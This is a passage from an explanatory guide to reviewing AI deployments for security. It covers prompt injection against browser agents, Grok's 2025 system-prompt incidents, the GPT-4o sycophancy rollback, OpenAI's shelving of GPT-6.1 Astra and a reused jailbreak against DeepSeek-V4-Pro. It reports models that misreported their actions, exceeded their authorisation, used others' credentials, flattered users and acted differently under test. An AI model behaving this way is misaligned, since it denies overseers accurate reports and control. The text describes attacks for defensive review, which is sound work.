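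An attacker can also send the same email to 1,000 people whose browser agents read their mail. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 percent per attempt, the attack would succeed against one of them on average. The chance of at least one success would be 63 percent if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, because everyone gets the same email. Most such emails would fool no agents, while a rare good one might work in hundreds of inboxes. Sending them costs almost nothing, so the attacker can keep trying new ones until one works.

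### The Agents Rule of Two

Since testing can't bring the rate to a guaranteed zero, a design rule can limit what a successful attack achieves. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces its rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which reads messages from all kinds of senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. According to the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

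- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

According to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties for a task should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C covers any change the agent can make, as well as ways to send data out, so the rule also applies to the deleted emails in Anthropic's test, where no data leaked.

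A browser agent with the user's logins has all three properties. It reads pages that strangers wrote, it can open the user's accounts, and it can click and type. To follow the rule, a team has to remove one of these properties.

B is the easiest to remove. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent can compare sofa prices without access to anyone's account, but it can't reorder something from the user's purchase history. OpenAI also lets users sign in to particular sites during a task, which brings B back for those sites only.

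The team could try to remove A by restricting the agent to approved websites, as administrators can in Claude for Chrome. This works for an internal dashboard that only staff can edit, but not for webmail or a shop with customer reviews, because an approved site can still display text written by strangers.

Removing C takes more than making the agent read-only, because the agent still sends a web address to a server each time it opens a page. The address can contain stolen data, as it did in the EchoLeak attack, so the agent would also need limits on which addresses it can open.

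As a design check, the rule is most useful when a proposal adds the third property. An assistant that reads web pages and the user's mail has A and B, and letting it click buttons would add C, so that proposal should get closer scrutiny even if the new feature looks small. But having only two properties doesn't make an agent safe. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair "Safe", yet a logged-out agent could still recommend a scam website to its user. The rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences.

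### Release with a known success rate

Most people who want a browser agent want it to use their accounts, so under the rule the team has to rely on supervision again, and someone has to decide whether that is enough. In August 2025, Willison (2025) thought it wasn't. He called Anthropic's 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. That standard would rule out every browser agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks like this, according to Fortune.

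The case for the pilot is that the attack success rate is only one part of the risk. The expected number of victims also depends on how many people use the agent and how often they encounter an attack, and the harm to each victim depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 people and excluded banks and other financial sites. It also argued that learning to defend browser agents was urgent because other companies' agents were already appearing. That is a reason to start testing soon, but it doesn't make the extension safer for the testers.

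By the same reasoning, the later stages look riskier. Suppose one user in 100 encounters an attack each month. With 1,000 users and an 11.2 percent success rate, there would be about one victim a month. With a million users and a 1.4 percent rate, there would be about 140. A team could therefore cut the success rate to an eighth and still end up with far more victims after widening access. More users would also attract more attackers.

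A pilot without incidents is weak evidence that a wide release would be safe, because few criminals will write an attack to target 1,000 people. A pilot is more useful for learning how people use the agent and how often the safeguards interrupt them unnecessarily. Before each new stage, the team has to repeat its attack tests with the current model, safeguards and attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic said that it wanted its rates "much closer to zero" before wider release, but it didn't name a figure, which left it free to decide later what was close enough.

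Confirmations are supposed to stop the attacks that remain. How many they stop depends on how often the agent asks before a harmful action and how often the user then refuses. If the agent asks 90 percent of the time and the user refuses half of those requests, confirmations stop 45 percent of these attacks.

The first of these numbers depends partly on the model. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask for confirmation, and tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. These tests covered an agent's own mistakes more broadly than planted instructions. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But a model that overlooks the policy won't ask, and the email in Anthropic's test tried to exploit this by claiming that no confirmation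 was necessary. Ordinary software that holds back every payment until the user approves it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The other number depends on the user. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that human approval shifts the burden to users, and treats it as well known that this fails. The worry is plausible for someone who has approved 50 harmless clicks and is asked to approve another. OpenAI's results measure what the agent does, so they don't settle how carefully a tired person reads each request.

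Anthropic has since stopped asking users to approve every action by default. In the generally available version of Claude for Chrome, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. With the classifier and the probes on, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and an attack success rate of 0.3 percent on Fable 5. Automatic approval avoids the fatigue people develop when approving actions, but a classifier can make the same mistake for every user. Reviewers should therefore treat a switch from human to automatic approval as a change to a safeguard and test it against human approval.

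The two approaches can work together if the product asks for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo. Blockchain.News describes an OpenAI check called Safe Url, also used in Atlas, that applies when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. It shows the user exactly what would be sent and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees. Other confirmations could be just as specific. Someone who has asked for an out-of-office reply may well click "yes" if the agent only asks whether to send an email, but would probably refuse if the question showed the chief executive's name and the first line of a resignation letter.

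## Edits to the system prompt: Grok in 2025

Someone who can edit the system prompt can change the model's behavior without a prompt injection, because the model receives the system prompt with every conversation and is trained to follow it. Changes to Grok's instructions caused three public incidents between February and July 2025.

Grok comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has been called SpaceXAI since July 2026. People can chat with Grok privately, or tag its account under a post on the social network X and get a public reply.

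### February: a change without confirmation

In February 2025, X users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had thought the line would help and released it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation."

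The missing control was segregation of duties, since one person could both write the line and deploy it. Users found the line because xAI deliberately let them read the system prompt. The company removed it after people pointed it out.

Babuschkin said that Musk wasn't involved and that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. In the statements Nolan quotes, he said "the system is working as it should" and announced no new control. Openness helped only after the edit had gone live, and the edit was unusually easy to spot because it named the company's owner. A second reviewer could have stopped it before release, even if the employee didn't yet know the company's culture.

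### May: a review that someone got around

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when users asked about a baseball player's salary, or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

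In its statement, quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code and track changes to it, so that the public could comment on every edit. It also promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

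By May, xAI had a review process, but someone could get around it. VentureBeat points out that xAI didn't say who made the change, exactly what it was or how it got past the process. The person might have had direct access to the live text, approved their own change or misused a procedure meant for emergencies. Each would need a different fix, so outsiders can't judge whether the checks xAI promised were the right ones.

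The motive is also unknown. VentureBeat suggests a political stunt, a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment. The motive matters little for deciding who should have access, because an outsider who stole the password of someone with edit rights could make the same change.

Grok's own explanations were not reliable evidence. They included a denial to CNBC that it had been programmed to promote "white genocide" and a later post claiming that a rogue employee had altered its prompts. A chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what happened, so investigators should rely on logs of who changed what.

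### July: old instructions return through the code

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated an "upstream code path", software that runs before the model and helps determine what it receives. The update unexpectedly brought back retired instructions and was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

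To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and checking how the answers changed. It blamed three passages, whose wording Willison (2025) also records. The first described Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

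According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

Grok had always read posts by strangers, but the restored lines gave those posts more influence. A user could fill a thread with extremist posts and then tag Grok, which had instructions to reflect the posts' tone. The posts didn't need to contain any commands, so a classifier looking for planted commands would have found none. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", though Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

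xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the code update. Even if someone did, a reviewer looking only at the changed code might not have seen the instructions it would add. The missing control was a check of the complete prompt that the model would receive after the update.

xAI was also slow to respond, though it had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. It said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. But the 16-hour period that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so the bot kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed. xAI later said it had removed the retired code and restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse, and promised to publish the new prompt.

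xAI's explanation may also be incomplete, because the code update on Monday night can't explain a reply Grok posted the weekend before. *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an MS NOW opinion piece, describes a thread from that weekend in which Grok claimed that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood's major studios and influence what they produce. Grok had earlier criticised such claims as antisemitic myths. Over the same weekend as the thread, xAI had added a line to the public prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok's answers vary, so this doesn't prove that the new line caused the change.

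xAI evidently didn't think that line was the problem. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the prompts after the fix told Grok to always assume bias in the media and on X.

### Publishing prompts as a control

In May, xAI's main promise to the public was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, but this wouldn't have exposed the change that xAI blamed in July. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend doesn't appear in the history of the published prompts. People at xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, which he called "clearly not adequate for the job". He suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever xAI releases a new prompt.

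Automatically copying the file in which xAI's staff write the prompt would miss anything that other software added afterwards. To show the July change, xAI would have had to publish the finished prompt sent to the model. Even then, somebody would have had to read it overnight and recognise that advice about tone was dangerous.

The public copy did show edits that xAI chose to publish. In mid-July 2025, users found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt and published the new wording, which Willison (2025) quotes: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

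It is doubtful that xAI has kept its promise since then. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave September 2 as the date of the last prompt update. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, gives December 2025. Either xAI left its prompts unchanged for about five months or it stopped publishing the changes.

The second explanation seems more likely. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection of prompts extracted from AI products, includes one for Grok 4.2, a model missing from the Institute's list of what xAI has published. xAI had released Grok 4.6 by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

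In July 2026 the company released the code of Grok Build, its programming agent, including the system prompts. Willison (2026) found that the release consisted of a single entry with no earlier history. Readers can see the released prompts but not how they had changed, so they cannot review the edits.

Of the nine companies in the Institute's index, only xAI and Anthropic publish the system prompts of their products. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them, but it leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. A reader of the log could therefore miss a change to the description of a tool that sends email.

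Publishing a system prompt can expose an edit that the company would rather not defend in public, as it did in February. But publication comes when the change is already live, or later, and relies on the company to copy the text faithfully, so it can't replace approval before release.

### A prompt edit that passed its tests

An authorised and tested edit can still do harm, even when no attack is involved. For example, the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 reduced the product's quality.

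Anthropic had written the line for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and released both on the same day. But the line also affected two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that the line did harm when combined with other prompt changes, which is one reason reading a new line by itself isn't enough. The company now tells its engineers to restrict any change meant for one model to that model.

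Two other changes to Claude Code in the preceding weeks made the problem harder to find. One resembled the July failure at xAI because it was a code change that altered what the model received. On March 26, Anthropic released code meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had done things. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

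Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like general, inconsistent decline. Some staff were also using a different build from the public one. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public build. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

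These cases provide little evidence of how much a prompt's wording affects security. xAI named the lines it blamed but gave no figures, and Anthropic's figure measured quality rather than security. OpenAI's tests of its confirmation policy provide more direct evidence. The policy prevented a much larger share of unauthorised transactions on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-6 Astra, so an instruction's measured effect on one model may not carry over to another.

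### Approving a prompt edit

The furniture shop needs to know who can change the assistant's live instructions. Fowler (2026) observes in *Braintrust's Ankur Goyal*, a post for the password company 1Password, that prompts are often stored outside the code, in a database or online dashboard. A product manager can edit them there without review, and sometimes without leaving a record. The shop should list everyone with this access, including outside contractors and automated accounts, and remove it from those who don't need it.

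xAI found in May that a written rule requiring someone to review each edit isn't enough. The live assistant should load only text that a second person has approved, so that an employee who skips the review can't change what customers see. This could cause delays in an emergency, so the shop can let any employee on call restore an earlier approved version alone, while requiring a second person for new wording.

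Next, reviewers have to find every source of text that ends up in the prompt. At the shop these might be the standing instructions, marketing's current offers and delivery notices from the warehouse. Fowler warns that developers can change an assistant's behaviour by altering a template or adding a new source of retrieved text, without thinking of either as a prompt change.

To catch this, the shop can save the complete prompt the model receives in a fixed set of test conversations and compare it with the baseline prompt. It should do this for ordinary code updates too. If an update that isn't supposed to change the prompt adds three lines to it, the release should stop until somebody can explain them.

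A reviewer then reads the exact changes to the prompt and asks whose text each new line would make more influential. If marketing adds a harmless-sounding instruction to "match the tone of our customers' reviews", anyone who can post a review could affect how the assistant talks to everyone else. Most readers would probably have approved at least two of the passages xAI blamed, which look like ordinary style advice.

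After reading a new prompt, the team therefore has to test it with the model that will run it. Fowler reports a minimum procedure from Ankur Goyal, whose company, Braintrust, sells tools for this kind of testing. Before a prompt change goes out, people read representative answers. The team then turns their judgements into automatic scores, tests hundreds of examples, and checks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers by hand.

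This would probably have caught the May edit, because even a question about baseball triggered it. But it might have missed the July lines if all the sample threads were friendly. The shop should also have a stored attack suite, a collection of past attacks to run on every new version.

Testing a prompt edit can take many attempts because its effect may be small. Suppose an edit doubles the true attack success rate from 2 to 4 percent. With 100 independent attempts on each version, the shop should expect about two successes before the edit and four after, but about a quarter of the time the new version will look no worse than the old one. With 2,000 attempts on each, it should expect about 40 and 80, and the new version will almost always look worse.

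Even a good result doesn't show whether the assistant should have its current access. Fowler recommends reviewing prompts and access together, since an edit can lead an agent to use a permission it already had but never used. If the shop adds an instruction to "resolve complaints in one conversation", its assistant may start issuing refunds that it previously passed to staff. The reviewer should check the refund limit before approving that instruction, even though the limit hasn't changed.

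The prompt also shouldn't contain secrets such as API keys, unpublished discount codes or the lowest price the shop would accept. *System Prompts Leaks* has prompts from OpenAI and Google products as well as Grok, so the shop should assume that customers will eventually read its own prompt. For the same reason, the prompt shouldn't include any defence that works only while attackers don't know the wording.

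Finally, the shop needs a rollback that restores everything that determines the prompt. In July, restoring an old prompt file wouldn't have helped xAI if the code had kept adding the retired lines. The shop should practise the rollback and then check that the complete prompt matches the approved one. It should also record which model it tested with each version, because restoring an old prompt after changing models creates a combination that nobody has tested.

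## Model updates at OpenAI: GPT-4o in 2025 and stage reviews in 2026

The edits to the instructions of Grok and Claude Code left the models unchanged. A model update is harder to review, because it can alter many behaviours at once and the reviewer has no new line of text to read.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company approved the update and why it didn't catch the problem.

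This was a failure in the model's behaviour that no attacker caused, and OpenAI reports no loss of security. But a model that had become easier to attack would have gone through the same reviews and could have passed them for some of the same reasons.

### The reviews and which of them could block a launch

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model further, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might score whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

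OpenAI often tested many small adjustments to this training separately, then combined them into a single model and reviewed the result. The reviews fell into four groups.

| Review | What it looked at | Power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None stated |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | None stated |
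| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, but tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress |
| Small A/B tests | Whether a small number of users preferred the new version to the old one | None stated |

The safety evaluations for the most capable models also covered help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI added red-teaming for those models and for products with risky new features. It doesn't say whether the April update qualified for either.

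Harm by a malicious user includes jailbreaks, but OpenAI's account of its reviews doesn't mention prompt injection. It is therefore unclear whether a blocking test in April 2025 would have caught a model that had become more likely to obey planted instructions.

### Why the update passed

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

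One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gave no figures and published this explanation a week after the update went out, so the cause of the failure is less certain than the fact that it happened.

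No test in the approval process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch reviews. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model.

That A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. Training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test also counted those ratings as one measure of success. If people like flattery, a flattering model does well on both. A security team makes the same mistake if it trains a model to resist a set of attacks and then tests it only on those attacks.

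A/B tests can also miss security problems, because few people in a small test will come across a planted instruction, and someone whose data leaks through an invisible image has no reason to press thumbs-down.

Some of the expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good metrics and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers, and compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage.

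This is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and few updates would go out if every vague complaint stopped a release. A team could instead treat unease as a reason to run another test. It would ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, send the same messages to the baseline and the new version many times, and compare the answers before deciding. For GPT-4o, this might have taken a day or two.

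OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could only measure them roughly and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and planned an opt-in early test phase for users willing to give direct feedback.

### Changes that pass separately and fail together

Security defences can also combine badly. Suppose the furniture shop's model ignores 90 percent of the instructions planted in reviews, and a classifier blocks 90 percent of the rest. If the two defences fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get through.

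The shop plans two changes. The first is a new model that is friendlier but ignores only 70 percent of planted instructions. The second is a looser classifier that should stop blocking harmless reviews but catches only 70 percent of the attacks that reach it. Either change alone would raise the attack success rate from 1 to 3 percent. Both together would raise it to 9 percent, because 30 percent of attacks would get past the model and 30 percent of those would get past the classifier. If the shop tests the changes separately and rejects only those that raise the rate above 5 percent, it will approve both and go live with a rate of 9 percent.

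Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impossible, since 20 small adjustments can be combined in more than a million ways. The shop should instead run its stored attack suite on the exact combination it plans to release and compare the result with the baseline. If the attack success rate has risen, the team can remove changes one at a time to find the cause, as xAI and Anthropic did with lines of their prompts.

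This is also a reason to keep releases small. OpenAI was right to review the combined model before launch, but because the update contained several changes, it could say afterwards only that each "may have played a part".

### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the model clearly wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

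The prompt edit was a sensible stopgap, since a company can change a prompt much faster than it can replace a model for all its users. But it was also a change, made at night to a model that was already misbehaving, and an emergency edit like this needs at least a quick run of the attack suite. The team should also decide whether to remove the edit after the rollback, because they wrote it for the newer model.

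A 24-hour rollback could be too slow for a security failure. Once attackers know that a planted review triggers refunds, they can post many more before the old model is back. The shop would do better to switch off the refund tool immediately, which works whatever model is running, and then roll back at a safer pace. If it rents its model from a supplier, it should ask in advance how long the supplier will keep the previous version available.

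OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes said too little about what had changed. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. Without such notices, a company that builds on someone else's model may not know there is a change to review.

### From research to internal use to release

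OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a much longer path to release for the company's most capable models, with three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in closed-off research environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally makes it available outside the company. It evaluates the model and its safeguards at every stage and requires a safety review before the model can advance. OpenAI made these reviews stricter after its own agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

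OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring while a model is in research, and more on the model's own behaviour and limits in the surrounding system as its access widens.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access.

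However, OpenAI warns that internal use reflects how its researchers work and may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Staff who mostly ask a model to write code might never have noticed how GPT-4o answered someone seeking advice about a marriage.

Internal use also carries risks. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's employees can give models access to Slack, internal code and more of the internet. A model with that access can read private data and send it out, so moving a model from research to internal use deserves the same scrutiny as a new customer feature.

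### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, and that in some of them it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to the user.

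Both faults matter to security even without an attacker. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help, so users would have relied on its reports to know what it had done. If an attacker hijacks an agent that misreports its actions, the user is less likely to notice. An agent that exceeds its task may also use permissions that the reviewers expected to go unused.

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. In September 2026, it held back a flagship model partly because of deception. That decision is the best public evidence that OpenAI changed its practice as it had promised.

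OpenAI held back the successor to GPT-6 Astra because of how the model tended to behave, not how dangerous its abilities were. A test of abilities alone wouldn't have measured those tendencies. GPT-6 Astra itself was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards.

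One shelved model is limited evidence, though. The news reports don't give failure rates or the threshold for release. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure that month. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the decision came amid growing scrutiny of AI safety, soon after chief executive Sam Altman had endorsed a call to slow development. Outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release in a month with less pressure.

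### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides how to handle the most serious risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisers and decision-makers therefore all work for the company that wants to release the model.

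The framework defines harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A rise in prompt injection that emptied a few hundred customers' accounts would fall far below this threshold. OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a model which passes under this framework resists everyday attacks as well as the last one did.

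Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would update the framework to bring its newer safeguards together. The November post says only that the company's conclusions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. It doesn't specify which decisions go to the group or who can approve the rest.

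### Safety cases and the evidence for them

OpenAI now also asks for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

A checklist might include whether the furniture shop has tested for prompt injection. A safety case would need a specific claim, for instance that no planted review can cost the shop more than £50 per order. It would support that claim with reasons and evidence, such as a refund limit in ordinary software and tests of whether it could be exceeded. It would also list assumptions, including that the refund tool is the only way to move money. If someone later proposes a tool that issues vouchers, the reviewer can see that this assumption no longer holds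 and the argument needs redoing.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing a framework for them. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines therefore didn't set out what a safety case for a public release should contain.

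*How we measure alignment* describes the evidence behind OpenAI's decisions on training and release. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. When OpenAI finds a failure, it often builds a fixed test and runs it on each new model to look for regressions. The tests in its GPT-6.2 system cards check whether a model gets around restrictions or misleads users about obstacles, behaviors similar to the faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra.

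A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated their failure rate. But models that scored better in the tests tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a reviewer compare a new version with the baseline, even if the failure rate it measures is wrong.

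OpenAI also removes identifying details from past conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. This might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy before launch if OpenAI had scored the answers for it. For tasks that need tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal to the model being tested that the task isn't real.

OpenAI searches for unanticipated failures by giving AI agents a large computing budget to provoke bad behaviour, adjusting each attempt to the last response. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records for lost data without telling the user. When a confirmed finding reveals a gap in its tests, OpenAI turns it into a new fixed test. It plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

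### What outsiders can check

Users could see GPT-4o's sycophancy for themselves, and they can see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October. OpenAI publishes system cards for the models it releases. The one for GPT-6 Astra includes results for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. Outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of the contents of the stage reviews, the reasons for approving a model and the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. The same is true of its risk assessments under the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what EU law calls systemic risks.

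Outside researchers may soon be able to check more of this. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work with its internal models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

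The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest and should include information on how test results influence release decisions.

The terms also limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

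In September, Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the programme gives them far less access than that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

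The furniture shop won't get even that much access to its supplier. It can read the system card, but the supplier didn't test the new model with the shop's prompt, reviews and refund tool. Before switching, the shop has to run its own attack suite on the new model with all three in place, and it should keep the old model available until it has compared the results.

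## Testing jailbreak defences again on a new model: Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

When a supplier releases a new model, the easiest security test is to replay the attacks a team has already collected. In 2026, this would have been enough to find a serious weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the evidence of a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1 came from newly generated attacks.

### An old jailbreak that still worked

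DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Its maker, the Chinese company DeepSeek, also offers it as an online service. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published tests of that service in *Security Stress Test*. They asked for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that the model blocked every request when they asked plainly.

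They then added a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on V4-Pro every time without changes, took about 15 minutes of effort, and required only the ability to send the model a message. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, but they also required control of the system prompt, which customers of a finished product normally don't have.

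V4-Pro would have passed a pre-launch checklist that only required it to refuse harmful requests. Running a stored attack suite that included this jailbreak would have exposed the problem in minutes.

A comparison with the baseline might still have shown no regression, because the attack success rate doesn't rise if the jailbreak works equally well on V3.2 and V4-Pro. But a more capable model can give an attacker better help, and Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Reviewers should therefore look at the new model's attack success rate as well as the change from the old model's.

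DeepSeek can add defences to its online service, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its own copy has to add a defence itself, such as a classifier, or move to another model.

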